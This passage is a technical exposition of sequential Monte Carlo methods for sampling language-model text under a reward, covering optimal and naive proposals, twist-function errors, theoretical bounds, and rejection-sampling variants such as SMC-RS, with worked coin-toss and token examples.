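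They prove that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for this. The intermediate targets must be the true prefix distributions of the reward-tilted target, and the proposal must be the target's own next-step distribution. The first condition means that V̂ equals V* up to a constant for each length. When it holds, the one-step optimal proposal automatically satisfies the second.

With a perfect twist, the optimal proposal samples the target exactly using a single particle. For 100 coin tosses, the naive proposal with the same twist had an error of 0.91 with one particle and still had an error of 0.04 with 32.

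The one-particle sampler is widely used under several names, usually with an imperfect twist function. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, call it action-level rejection sampling, after the method they use to draw each step. Zhu and Lu call it single-particle guided SMC. They count locally constrained decoding, which generates text under rules such as a grammar, as another instance.

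### A misleading twist

Neither the definition of the optimal proposal nor the proof assumes that the twist is good. A small example shows what happens when it is bad. The first token is a or b with equal probability, and every finished text has reward 1. The target is therefore the base model, and a should come first half the time. But the twist is 4/3 for the text a, 2/3 for the text b, and 1 for the empty text and all texts of two or more tokens.

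The optimal proposal draws *a* with probability 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3. With a single particle, that draw is always the output, because there are no other particles' weights to compare with its own. The naive proposal draws *a* with probability 1/2, which is exactly the right output probability when there is one particle.

With two particles, sampling with the optimal proposal becomes more accurate. In the first round both weights are Z(empty text)/V̂(empty text) = 1, so there is no reason to resample. In the second round a particle beginning with a has weight 1/(4/3) = 3/4, and one beginning with b has weight 1/(2/3) = 3/2. Both particles begin with a with probability 4/9, and they differ with probability 4/9. If they differ, the sampler picks a with probability 1/3. The output therefore begins with a with probability 4/9 + 4/27, or about 0.593.

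The naive proposal gets worse with a second particle if it resamples in every round. Now the first-round weights are unequal, 4/3 and 2/3, so resampling favours a, and two particles are too few to undo this reliably in the next round. The table gives the probability that the output begins with a.

| Particles | Optimal proposal | Naive proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.593 | 0.546 |
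| 32 | 0.506 | 0.506 |

This is consistent with the variance theorem. In the first round, the optimal proposal's weights have zero variance and the naive proposal's have a variance of 1/9. The optimal proposal also reproduces the intermediate target exactly, since that distribution assigns *a* probability 2/3. But the intermediate target is wrong, and a sampler that follows it closely has more to correct later. The optimal proposal for a block of two steps would have drawn *a* with probability 1/2, because Z(*a*) and Z(*b*) are both 1.

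Zhu and Lu describe the optimal proposal as minimising the variance of the estimated normalising constant. In the example, this holds for each step taken separately but not for the whole sequence. The weights of a single naive particle multiply to 1, the true value of C, whichever token it draws. With the optimal proposal, the product is 3/4 or 3/2.

The example is chosen to favour the naive proposal, since the base model already matches the target and any influence from the twist can only do harm. When the reward matters and the twist is roughly right, ignoring the twist usually does more harm than following it. But "optimal" means optimal for a given V̂, so a user who does not know how good V̂ is cannot infer from the name that the proposal will give better texts.

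A twist can also be accurate but lag one token behind. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a twist that gives each text the true value of the same text without its last token. For the coins, V̂(xa) is then the same whether a is 0 or 1, so the optimal proposal is a fair coin, the same as the naive one. Only the last toss is different, because the twist of a finished text is φ. With one particle, SMC does nearly as badly as the base model, even though the twist is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 once we rescale it at each length. Using several particles still helps, since the weight Z(x)/V̂(x) is larger when the previous token was good. SMC then does about as well as it would with the naive proposal and a perfect twist.

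### How far one particle can go wrong

Twists used in practice lie between V* and these examples. Zhu and Lu define the Bellman error ε so that V̂(x)/Z(x) and Z(x)/V̂(x) are both at most 1 + ε, and they show that the one-particle sampler's total variation distance from the target is at most 2Tε (Theorem 4.3).

The proof bounds how much the error grows from one length to the next. The next intermediate target gives xa a probability proportional to π_ref(x) π_ref(a | x) V̂(xa). We can sample from this target by drawing a parent x with probability proportional to π_ref(x) Z(x) and then drawing a step a from the optimal proposal. The one-particle sampler draws its step the same way, but its parents approximate the current intermediate target, which is proportional to π_ref(x) V̂(x). Since Z and V̂ are within a factor of 1 + ε of each other, the distributions proportional to π_ref(x) Z(x) and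 π_ref(x) V̂(x) are at most 2ε apart. Applying the same random step to two distributions cannot move them further apart, so each round adds at most 2ε to the error.

Zhu and Lu conclude that the bound is informative only when the Bellman error is below 1/(2T). At T = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.4. But its constant is larger than necessary. Two distributions proportional to π_ref Z and π_ref V̂ can differ by at most ε/(2+ε), so the sampler's error is below Tε/2, which is 0.1 here.

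The error can grow in proportion to T. Extend the misleading twist to T tokens, with a reward of 1 for every text. Let V̂ be (1+ε) to the power of the number of steps left if the text begins with a, and the reciprocal of that if it begins with b. For the empty text, let V̂ be the average of the two first-token values. With each token, the twist moves toward the true value of 1 by a factor of only 1 + ε, so the Bellman error is small. But the probabilities for the first token contain the whole accumulated error. With T = 20 and ε = 0.01, the sampler begins with a 59.3% of the time, an error of 0.093, which is close to the improved limit of 0.1.

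Here the Bellman error is small even though the error in the first values is larger. Rohatgi and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which V̂ is close to V* for every partial text. Their example has three tokens, a, b and c, which the base model draws with equal probability. The reward is 1 for texts without a c and 0 for the rest, so under the target each token is a or b with equal probability. The twist is exact unless the latest token is a, in which case it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε_V.

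The one-particle sampler never draws a c, but it draws a with probability (1+ε_V)/(2+ε_V) instead of 1/2. This small bias is in the same direction at every step, so the expected number of a's is too high by about Tε_V/4, while the standard deviation of that number is √T/2. The total variation error therefore grows at least in proportion to ε_V√T until it approaches 1. For ε_V = 0.1, the error is about 0.19 at T = 100 and 0.98 at T = 10,000.

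Here ε_V measures the error relative to V*, not the Bellman error. In this example the Bellman error is about half of ε_V, so Zhu and Lu's theorem gives an upper bound of about Tε_V. The two results are consistent because many independent errors are partly masked by the text's natural variation, which leaves a factor of √T, whereas a single early choice can be affected by the full sum of the later errors.

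Rohatgi and colleagues also identify a case in which errors do not build up. If V̂ obeys the recursion throughout, it is the exact value function for some other terminal reward, and one particle samples exactly from the distribution tilted by that reward. The only error is then the difference between the two rewards. A twist that a network learns by regression need not obey the recursion, since the network fits each partial text's value separately.

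Despite this build-up, the same imperfect values are enough to reach the target if the sampler may also delete its latest token, with a probability that depends on the twist. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that their backtracking algorithm converges to the target in a number of moves that grows roughly as T², provided that V̂ stays within a constant factor of V* and the terminal reward is exact. They also trained small networks to estimate the values in the three-token example. For texts of five to ten tokens, the one-particle sampler was further from the target than the backtracking sampler, especially for the longer texts.

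### What more particles add

Running many particles is another way to correct the errors, because the weights Z(x)/V̂(x) show where the twist has contradicted itself. Zhu and Lu's Theorem D.1 says that SMC with the optimal proposal has a total variation error of at most δ if

N ≥ ((1+ε)⁴ − 1) T² (1+ε)^(6T) / (2δ).

The optimal proposal's requirement does not depend on the ratio bound L, which enters the naive proposal's requirement as L⁶. With the naive proposal, two particles' current weights can differ by a factor of up to L², however good the twist. With the optimal proposal, every weight lies between 1/(1+ε) and 1+ε, so two weights differ by a factor of at most (1+ε)². The rest of the proof is the same, except that it keeps the small term that the naive version drops. That term makes the bias vanish when all weights are equal, so the requirement falls to zero as ε does. By the theorem,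 a single particle is enough for a perfect twist, which agrees with the global result.

The difference is greatest for tasks with right and wrong answers, where a wrong last step can make the value drop sharply and L become enormous. With the optimal proposal, the sampler rarely draws the wrong step, and the drop in value does not enter the weight.

When L is small, the advantage depends on ε. With T = 20, δ = 0.1, L = 3/2 and ε = 0.01, the optimal proposal needs about 270 particles and the naive one about 3,500, according to their theorems. At ε = 0.1, the optimal proposal's requirement is the larger one, at about 86 million against 60 million, but this reversal is an artefact of the rounding at the end of the proofs. The ratio Z(x)/V̂(x) is an average of one-step changes in V̂, so it cannot exceed L, and in the unrounded bounds each round contributes no more for the optimal proposal than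 for the naive one.

At T = 20 and ε = 0.0025, the one-particle bound (Theorem 4.3) guarantees an error of at most 0.1, while the SMC theorem (Theorem D.1) requires 28 particles for the same guarantee. More generally, when ε is of order δ/T, one particle is enough, but the SMC theorem requires a number proportional to T. Zhu and Lu infer in Remark D.3 that an SMC sampler with far fewer than T particles may not outperform a single particle.

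Their explanation is that a single particle never uses its weight. We can equally regard the single-particle method as a sampler whose weights are all 1. It then has no random error from reweighting, but it has a fixed bias of order Tε. Using several particles can remove that bias, but resampling them adds noise, and the weights used for resampling may be misleading.

Two upper bounds can't show which sampler is better, but in a variation on the misleading twist, adding a second particle makes the output less accurate. Every text again has reward 1 but is now three tokens long. The twist is 1 everywhere except at length two, where it is 4/3 if the text begins with a and 2/3 if it begins with b. The first token is already fixed by then, so the error doesn't affect how any token is drawn, and one particle samples the target exactly. With two particles, resampling in every round uses the faulty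 values. The second round favours texts that begin with a, and the third only partly reverses this, so the output begins with a 54.6% of the time.

Resampling too readily causes the harm in this case. The unequal weights have an effective sample size of 1.8 out of 2, so a sampler that resamples only when this falls below half of N would keep them without resampling. They would then cancel exactly in the next round, and two particles would be as accurate as one.

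## Why the optimal proposal usually cannot be sampled exactly

For a coin text, a sampler can draw from the optimal proposal by evaluating the twist twice, once for each possible toss. For a language model, the difficulty depends on which optimal proposal is used. The globally optimal proposal requires the exact value function V*, which averages the reward over every possible ending of the text and is almost never easy to compute. The one-step optimal proposal requires only the twist V̂, but it has to average V̂ over every possible next step, which is sometimes easy.

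### Computing the exact value function

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 texts of 20 tokens. To draw the first token from the globally optimal proposal, a sampler needs V* for each of the 100,000 possible first tokens, and each value is an average over 10^95 endings. After ten tokens, 10^50 endings remain. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the optimal twist as unavailable, and *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) calls the same calculation "typically intractable".

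An average over many outcomes can still be easy to compute. Twenty coin tosses have about a million outcomes, but the formula for V* needs only the number of ones so far. In general, though, V* cannot be computed efficiently unless P = NP. This follows from a result that Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, using the knapsack problem. The task is to find a subset of T whole numbers that adds up to a given total. A text of T binary tokens marks which numbers to include, the base model generates each token as a fair coin toss, and φ is 1 if the total is right and 0 otherwise. Checking a finished text only requires adding up the chosen numbers, but finding a correct text is NP-hard. Anyone who could compute V* efficiently could solve the problem by choosing, at each step, a token with V* above zero.

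In a second example, the difficulty lies in the base model. The text must contain an even number of ones. The base model tosses fair coins until the last token, which it then chooses to make the number of ones odd, unless the earlier tokens match a secret sequence. Only by trying sequences can a sampler discover the secret one, and on average it has to try about half of the 2^(T−1) candidates. (Botta and colleagues give the bound as all 2^(T−1), which is the worst case for a fixed search order.)

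Both problems become easy with a perfect process verifier, which reports whether a partial text can still be completed correctly. Checking every possible token at every position takes at most 2 million checks for the 20-token text. But the verifier gives less information than V*, which also measures how likely a good ending is. Suppose a text records three fair coin tosses as 0s and 1s and must include at least one 0. The target gives each of the seven valid texts probability 1/7, so it starts with a 0 4/7 of the time. A sampler that only avoids tokens the verifier rejects starts with a 0 half the time, because both first tokens can still lead to a valid text. It outputs 110 with probability 1/4 and each of the other valid texts with probability 1/8.

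### Averaging the twist over every next step

Once we replace V* with a twist V̂, we no longer need to consider endings, but we still have to evaluate π_ref(a | x) V̂(xa) for every next step a and sum the results to get the one-step normaliser Z(x). When a step is a token, the language model computes π_ref(a | x) for every a in a single pass. The amount of computation needed for the values V̂(xa) depends on how the twist works.

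*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) distinguishes two reward model designs. A V-style model scores the text with one candidate token attached, so it needs a separate pass for each candidate. A Q-style model reads the text once, and its output layer scores every possible next token, just as a language model gives a probability for each.

If a V-style scorer rereads the whole text for each candidate, scoring the full vocabulary at every step of a 200-token text means processing about 2 billion tokens. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) avoids the rereading with a reward model that processes text in one direction only, so it can store its work on earlier tokens and process just the new one. That still means processing 20 million tokens, compared with 200 for one particle under the naive proposal. With the same number of scores, the naive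 proposal could run 100,000 particles, although each would also need its own pass through the base model. V-style methods therefore usually score only a few likely candidates, but the proposal is then no longer exactly optimal, and reweighting cannot recover tokens that were excluded from the candidates.

With a Q-style scorer, sampling from the exact optimal proposal takes little more compute than ordinary generation. Zhao and colleagues design their twist this way, and *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) presents a reward model that also returns the rewards of all next tokens at once. However, a Q-style model has to score each candidate token without processing it, which may make its scores less accurate. Inaccurate scores make the proposal worse, even though sampling from it is still fast.

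*GenARM* (2024) shows that one of the two obstacles can be removed without the other. Its reward for a text is the sum of the log-probabilities that a second, specially trained language model assigns to the tokens. If we set V̂ to the exponential of the reward so far, one pass of that model scores every possible next token, so we can sample the one-step optimal proposal exactly. But this V̂ does not account for how the text is likely to continue, so it generally differs from V*, and we still cannot sample the globally optimal proposal exactly.

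Some rules are also quick to check for every token. Loula and colleagues note that if the text must follow a regular expression or a context-free grammar (two standard ways of defining the syntax of a formal language), algorithms can check tens of thousands of continuations in parallel. The twist is then 1 for allowed continuations and 0 for the rest, and Z(x) is the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed tokens.

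Even so, exact one-step sampling can lead to a dead end. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule against words of more than five letters. A model might write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but the next token must end the word. Z(x) is tiny at this point, so resampling will probably drop the particle. V* would have been low before the model began the word.

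Other checks have no such shortcut. Suppose V̂ depends on running a partly written program against a test that takes a tenth of a second. Checking 100,000 possible next tokens one after another would take nearly three hours for each token of the program. Loula and colleagues therefore use only the fast checks in the proposal and account for the slow ones in the weights.

### When a step is a sentence

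If steps are sentences, a sampler cannot list them all, because there are 10^100 possible sentences of 20 tokens and no limit on sentence length. Choosing a sentence with probability proportional to π_ref(a | x) V̂(xa) is itself a reward-tilted sampling problem, in which the sentence is the whole text and V̂ is the terminal reward. To solve it token by token, a sampler would need the average of V̂ over all the ways of finishing the sentence. That average plays the role of V* within the sentence, so each step contains the same problem that V̂ was meant to avoid.

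This is not a problem for the coins, because the formula for V* also applies in the middle of a block, so we can draw a block of 20 tosses one toss at a time. We cannot do this with a reward model that scores only complete sentences.

Sentence probabilities can also be difficult to compute. Someone who runs the model directly and knows which tokens it produced can multiply the token probabilities to get the probability of that token sequence, so Zhu and Lu's description of sentence probabilities as typically intractable to compute exactly is too strong in that case. But the same sentence can often be divided into tokens in several ways, and some interfaces return only text. The sentence probabilities cancel in the weights of the naive and optimal proposals, although the optimal proposal's weight contains Z(x), which the sampler has to estimate from samples. For most other proposals, the weight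 includes the ratio π_ref(a | x)/q(a | x), so the sampler needs the sentence's probability under both distributions.

Despite these problems, using sentences as steps has practical advantages. If a 400-token answer is divided into 20 sentences, each particle is scored 20 times instead of 400, and some reward models are trained to judge complete reasoning steps.

The difference between tokens and sentences explains an apparent disagreement. Zhao and colleagues call the one-step optimal proposal tractable, while Zhu and Lu write that "it's hard to get the exact optimal proposal". In Zhao and colleagues' setup, each step generates one token, and the twist scores the whole vocabulary at once, except at the last token, where φ replaces the twist. In Zhu and Lu's, each step generates a sentence, and a separate reward model scores it. Zhu and Lu add in Remark D.5 that with tokens, computing Z(x)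 takes time proportional to the size of the vocabulary. That is fast if one pass gives all the scores but often impractical if each score needs its own pass, so generating one token per step isn't enough to make the optimal proposal tractable.

| Step | Scorer | Is exact sampling feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Any | Yes, with two scores |
| Token | Network that scores all next tokens in one pass | Yes, except perhaps for the last token |
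| Token | Grammar or regular expression | Yes |
| Token | Reward model that reads one candidate at a time | Rarely; about 100,000 scores per particle per step |
| Token | Slow check, such as running a program | No |
| Sentence | Reward model for complete sentences | No; the set of sentences is endless |

The table covers methods that evaluate all possible next steps. Rejection sampling can draw from the optimal proposal without evaluating every next step, but it has other drawbacks.

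### Why no proposal can make up for a poor twist

Even if sampling from the optimal proposal required no computation, the sampler would still depend on V̂, and the two lower bounds of Zhu and Lu mentioned earlier would still apply. These bounds cover SMC with any proposal that uses only samples from the base model and values of V̂, as well as methods that backtrack, provided that the algorithm only outputs texts it has built step by step.

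The first bound (Theorem 4.1) assumes only the ratio bound L. Its proof uses a hidden sequence that the sampler can find only by chance. In an example with L = 2, each text consists of 30 fair coin tosses, and u is a secret sequence of 20 tosses. The twist is 1 for every text of up to 20 tosses. With each further toss, it doubles if the first 20 tosses match u and halves otherwise. A finished text therefore has a reward of 2^10 if it starts with u and 2^(−10) otherwise.

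About one in a million (2^20) of the base model's texts begins with u. These texts have 2^20 times the reward of the others, so together they have slightly more than half of the target's probability. A sampler within total variation 1/3 of the target must therefore output such a text more than a sixth of the time.

The twist provides no information about u during the first 20 tosses. If the sampler tries Q sequences of 20 tosses, its chance of finding a randomly chosen u is at most Q/2^20. To succeed a sixth of the time, it has to try at least 2^20/6 sequences, or about 175,000. With L equally likely options per step, the bound is L^(2T/3)/6. The secret sequence takes up two thirds of the text because each remaining step multiplies the gap in reward by L², which offsets the low probability of matching two secret steps.

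In this example, the optimal proposal is the same as the naive one. At every length, V̂(xa) is equal for a = 0 and a = 1, so both proposals choose each bit with probability 1/2. With 32 particles, the chance that any of them begins with u is at most 0.00003. The exact value function does distinguish the two bits, since under the target the first bit matches u about three quarters of the time.

The theory of Golowich and colleagues also implies that the twist causes the failure. Action-level coverage is at most 2 here, because no probability can exceed twice that of a fair coin. But at length 20, the chi-square divergence between the true prefix distribution and the one built from V̂ is about 262,000. They point out that the optimal proposal can improve coverage if V̂ is accurate enough. In this example, coverage is already good, and changing the proposal does not change the divergence.

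The second bound is (1 + ε)^(2T/3) when the Bellman error is at most ε (Corollary 4.2). Its proof repeats the construction with 1 + ε in place of L. That would require a vocabulary of 1 + ε tokens, which is impossible for small ε. A simple repair is to use binary tokens and let the base model choose between them at only some of the secret steps, with the others fixed. The number of possible secret sequences can then be within a factor of two of (1 + ε)^(2T/3), so the bound weakens by at most that factor.

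With ε = 0.1, (1 + ε)^(2T/3) is about 575 at T = 100 and about 4 × 10^27 at T = 1,000. It stays bounded for errors of order 1/T, the case Zhu and Lu concentrate on. Their bounds also allow a running time polynomial in T when the error is slightly larger, of order (log T)/T.

These are worst-case results. Rescaling a twist at each length can sometimes remove a large Bellman error, as it does in the coin example when the twist is the reward so far. It can't remove the error in the secret-sequence example, where the twist rises for some texts and falls for others of the same length. The bounds don't cover a proposal with outside information, such as one trained on successful texts.

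The known lower bounds are much weaker when the twist is good. For twists within a constant factor of V* and bounded action-level coverage, Golowich and colleagues prove that particle methods that do not look ahead can still need at least on the order of log T / log log T particles. Their own algorithms need a number polynomial in T, and they leave open how much of that gap a better method could close.

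## Rejection sampling as an approximation to the optimal proposal

Even when there are infinitely many possible next sentences, a sampler can draw a few from the base model and compute V̂ for each. Rejection sampling then produces draws from the optimal proposal by discarding sentences with low V̂ more often than those with high V̂. The computation this takes depends on how strongly the twist favours some sentences over others, not on how many are possible.

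### The textbook method

Fix a partial text x and choose a number M that is at least as large as V̂(xa)/Z(x) for every next step a. The sampler draws a step a from the base model and accepts it with probability

V̂(xa) / (M Z(x)).

After a rejection it draws again. The probability that a trial both draws a and accepts it is

π_ref(a | x) × V̂(xa) / (M Z(x)) = q*(a | x) / M,

where q* is the optimal proposal. The factor 1/M is the same for every step, so the accepted step follows q* exactly. Summing over all steps shows that each trial succeeds with probability 1/M, so the sampler needs M draws on average.

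In the coin example with V̂ = V*, the ratio V̂(xa)/Z(x) is 4/3 for a 1 and 2/3 for a 0, so M can be 4/3. The sampler then accepts every 1 and half of the 0s. On average, it accepts two 1s and one 0 from every four draws, so an accepted token is a 1 with probability 2/3.

*Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time* (2021) describes the method geometrically. The sampler scatters points evenly under a curve M times as high as the base model's probabilities and keeps those that also lie under the curve of the optimal proposal. The kept points lie evenly under the lower curve, so their horizontal positions follow the optimal proposal. A larger M raises the upper curve, so the sampler rejects a larger share of the points.

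The smallest M that works is the largest value of V̂(xa)/Z(x), which we call K(x). K(x) is also the largest factor by which the optimal proposal raises the base model's probability of any next step. In the earlier proof example, the base model introduces a needed lemma 1% of the time, and the twist is 0.5 with the lemma and 0.001 without it, so Z is about 0.006 and K is about 83. Rejection sampling then needs about 83 sentences on average, which is many but still feasible, while listing every sentence is impossible. The number of trials varies, but the chance that n trials all fail is at most e^(−n/M), a standard bound that *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) also uses, so 385 trials are enough for a 99% chance of success here.

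The acceptance rule uses M and Z(x) only through their product, so the sampler can replace M Z(x) with any known upper bound on V̂ and never compute Z(x). For example, if V̂ estimates a probability of success, it cannot exceed 1, and the sampler can accept each step with probability V̂(xa). This is exact but may be slow. In the lemma example, it takes 167 draws on average instead of 83, because V̂ never exceeds 0.5.

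### Estimating the normaliser

If the only available bound is on the ratio V̂(xa)/Z(x), the sampler needs a value for Z(x). Zhu and Lu's Algorithm 3 estimates Z(x) before it starts accepting or rejecting candidates. The user supplies M and a permitted failure probability δ. The algorithm works as follows, with natural logarithms.

1. Set n = 4M log(4/δ).
2. Draw n next steps from the base model and average their twist values. Call the average Ẑ.
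3. Make up to n trials. In each, draw a new step a from the base model and accept it with probability V̂(xa)/(MẐ), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Return the first accepted step.
4. If all n trials fail, draw one more step from the base model and return it without any test.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi proved the guarantee for this procedure in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025). If M is at least 4K(x), there is an event of probability at least 1 − δ conditional on which the returned step follows the optimal proposal exactly, so its overall distribution is within total variation distance δ of the optimal proposal.

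An estimated Ẑ can still give exact samples because it scales every step's acceptance probability by the same factor. An error in Ẑ makes the sampler accept too often or too rarely, but it does not change the relative chances of the steps as long as no acceptance ratio exceeds 1.

The factor of 4 in the condition on M allows for error in Ẑ. When M is at least 4K(x), no ratio can exceed 1 unless Ẑ is less than a quarter of Z(x). If Ẑ is too high, all the trials may fail. But even if it is four times too high, each trial succeeds with probability at least 1/(4M), so n trials all fail with probability at most e^(−n/(4M)) = δ/4. Ẑ can therefore be wrong by a factor of 4 in either direction, and an average of n draws is very unlikely to be off by more.

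For the coins, M is 4 × 4/3 = 16/3. With δ = 0.01, the estimate takes 4 × 16/3 × log 400, or about 128 draws, and the trials then take about five more. Scoring both possible tosses would take two evaluations. The guarantee is very conservative in this example. Ẑ always lies between 2/3 and 4/3 of Z(x), so M = 2 would be enough. The chance that 128 trials all fail is far below one in a million.

The number of draws depends on δ only through a logarithm, so reducing δ adds relatively few draws. A run with 32 particles and 100 steps calls the procedure 3,200 times, so keeping the chance of any failure in the run below 1% requires a δ of about 0.000003. This raises the number of draws for the estimate from 128 to 300.

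### Choosing M

If M is too small, some acceptance ratios exceed 1 and the procedure caps them at 1. The sampler then accepts all of those steps with the same probability, even if some are better than others. In the coin example with M = 1 and Ẑ = Z(x), it accepts every 1 and two thirds of the 0s, so it returns a 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3. If M is 2/3 or less, it accepts everything and is the same as the naive proposal.

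Adding particles does not remove this error if SMC keeps using the weight Z(x)/V̂(x), which is correct only for the optimal proposal. In the coin example, that weight is 1 for every particle, so 60% of the output tokens are 1s however large N is. The general weight formula would correct the error, as it did in the earlier example where the proposal drew a 1 with probability 0.6.

The lemma example shows a more serious failure. With M = 10 instead of 83 and the true value of Z, the sampler introduces the lemma 38% of the time, whereas the optimal proposal does so 83% of the time. Estimating Z can make this worse. There is a 9% chance that none of the 240 draws used for the estimate contains the lemma. In that case Ẑ is 0.001, about six times too low, and the sampler introduces the lemma only 9% of the time. The problem can't be detected from the draws, because they all have the same twist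 value.

*The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* analyses a stricter rule for sampling without a valid bound, which rejects every step whose ratio exceeds M. The accepted steps then follow the optimal proposal restricted to the remaining steps, and the total variation error is exactly the probability of the excluded steps under the optimal proposal. The rule therefore works well when that probability is small. In the lemma example, it would exclude the lemma, so the error would be 0.83.

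When M is too large, the output is still correct but takes more draws, because the draws for both the estimate and the trials grow in proportion to M. With M = 1,000, a single coin toss takes about 24,000 draws for the estimate and then about 1,000 trials. This problem is likely, because K(x) differs between partial texts and one value of M has to cover all of them. If the proof needs its lemma at just one point, M has to be at least 334 throughout, and the procedure draws about 8,000 sentences to estimate Z at every step, including routine ones.

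Zhu and Lu acknowledge that the procedure needs approximate knowledge of the true bound. Under their assumptions K(x) is at most L(1 + ε), where L is the ratio bound and ε the Bellman error, so 4L(1 + ε) is a safe choice for M. But anyone who knows L can use a simpler rule. V̂(xa) never exceeds L V̂(x), and the sampler already knows V̂(x) from the previous step. It can therefore accept a with probability

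V̂(xa) / (L V̂(x)).

This simpler rule samples the optimal proposal exactly, without an estimate of Z, and takes at most L(1 + ε) draws on average. It needs a bound only on increases in V̂, so the largest one-step increase can replace L. For the coins, that increase is 4/3, so the sampler needs 4/3 draws per token instead of about 133. Algorithm 3 is preferable when V̂(x) is often far above Z(x), because the simpler rule then rejects almost every draw.

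### The accepted step still needs a weight

Rejection sampling only draws the step, whichever rule the sampler uses. SMC must also compute the particle's weight, Z(x)/V̂(x), which again contains the normaliser.

This example, adapted from Lipkin and colleagues to use binary tokens, shows why the weight matters. Each text has two tokens and must end in 1. The base model generates 0 as the first token 90% of the time. The second token is 1 with probability 1% after a 0 and 99% after a 1. The twist is 1 for texts that can still end in 1 and 0 for all others.

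Rejection sampling always produces a valid text, but the rule does not constrain the first token, so 90% of the outputs are 01 and 10% are 11. Under the target, only 8.3% should be 01, because the base model produces 01 with probability 0.009 and 11 with probability 0.099. The weights Z(x)/V̂(x), which are 0.01 after a 0 and 0.99 after a 1, correct the proportions.

Zhu and Lu compute such weights in their Algorithm 6, which is SMC with the optimal proposal. In each round, the algorithm makes a separate set of draws from the base model for each particle's parent text and averages their twist values to estimate Z. It divides this average by the parent's twist to get the weight, and resamples the particles. Then it calls Algorithm 3 to draw a new step for each resampled particle.

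The algorithm does not reuse the estimate from inside Algorithm 3, which may be wrong by a factor of 4. Such an error is harmless in the acceptance rule because it affects all steps equally. But particles have different estimates, so an error in the weight makes SMC copy some particles too often and others too rarely in every round.

Zhu and Lu therefore require much higher precision. Their Lemma B.5 bounds the relative error with m draws by √(8K log(4/δ)/m) with probability 1 − δ, provided that m is at least 8K log(4/δ). In the coin example, this formula gives about 640,000 draws for an error of at most 1% with δ = 0.01. That is again pessimistic, since the standard deviation of the estimate falls to 1% after about 1,100 draws. But the square root is unavoidable, so making the estimate ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many draws, and this estimate accounts for most of the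 algorithm's computation.

Such a large budget also settles which M to use. Zhu and Lu suggest using the same number of draws for the precise estimate and for the trials, which corresponds to an M far above 4K, so the user no longer has to guess K separately. However, the acceptance probability falls in proportion as M grows, so the trials become slow too.

### Redrawing the parent

The two-token example suggests a way to get the weights with less computation. After a 0, rejection sampling takes 100 draws on average to find a valid token, and after a 1 it takes about one. We can therefore infer the weight a parent should have from how often the sampler rejects steps from it. A sampler that stays with one parent until it accepts a step discards this information, because every parent ends up with exactly one accepted step.

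Golowich and colleagues introduce SMC with rejection sampling (SMC-RS) as their Algorithm 2. It uses the information by choosing a new parent after every trial. Each round starts with N equally weighted partial texts and an empty set for their successors. The sampler then repeats three operations until that set contains N successors.

1. Pick one of the N partial texts, x, uniformly at random.
2. Draw a next step a from the base model.
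3. Add xa to the new set with probability V̂(xa)/(η V̂(x)), and otherwise discard it.

The parameter η must be at least the largest one-step rise in V̂, so that the probability in the third operation never exceeds 1. After the last round, the algorithm outputs a random member of the final set.

Bayes' rule gives the distribution of an accepted pair. The probability of a parent x and a step a, given acceptance, is proportional to the probability of drawing them times the probability of accepting them:

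P(x, a | accept) ∝ (1/N) × π_ref(a | x) × V̂(xa) / (η V̂(x)).

N and η are the same for all pairs, so they drop out. Multiplying and dividing by Z(x) then gives

P(x, a | accept) ∝ [ Z(x) / V̂(x) ] × [ π_ref(a | x) V̂(xa) / Z(x) ].

The first bracket is the parent's weight, and the second is the optimal proposal. An accepted pair therefore has a parent chosen in proportion to its weight and a step drawn from the optimal proposal. A sampler would get the same distribution by computing every Z(x), resampling the parents, and then drawing a step for each resampled parent. SMC-RS samples from this distribution without computing or estimating Z(x), and the accepted texts need no further weights.

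Suppose the two-token example has ten particles, nine starting with 0 and one starting with 1. A trial picks a 0 and then draws a valid token with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. It picks the 1 and draws a valid token with probability 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. So 8.3% of the accepted texts are 01, as in the target, even though nine of the ten particles start with 0. SMC-RS needs about 93 draws to accept ten texts. If each particle had to produce its own successor, the nine starting with 0 would need about 900 draws in total, and the resulting texts would still need weights.

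The earlier example of a misleading twist gives another check. In its second round, a particle beginning with token *a* has weight 3/4 and one beginning with *b* has weight 3/2. With η = 3/2, SMC-RS accepts half of the steps from the first particle and all from the second. An accepted text therefore begins with *a* with probability 1/3, as when SMC uses the exact weights.

Golowich and colleagues designed SMC-RS to avoid the interference between particles that makes SMC inaccurate even with a perfect twist. SMC-RS fixes the number of acceptances per round and lets the number of draws vary, whereas SMC with the naive proposal fixes the number of draws. In the coin example with η = 4/3, SMC-RS accepts every 1 and half of the 0s, regardless of what the other particles have drawn, so each accepted token is a 1 with probability exactly 2/3 for any N. With 32 particles, a round takes about 43 draws.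 The naive proposal takes 32, but its probability of a 1 is only 0.662.

This exactness is lost if the twist is imperfect, because the weights Z(x)/V̂(x) then differ between parents, and a parent's share of the successors depends on which other parents are in the set. Some interference therefore remains, and the error bound for SMC-RS depends on how inaccurate the twist is. With a single particle, there is only one parent to choose, so the weight has no effect and SMC-RS becomes ordinary rejection sampling from the optimal proposal.

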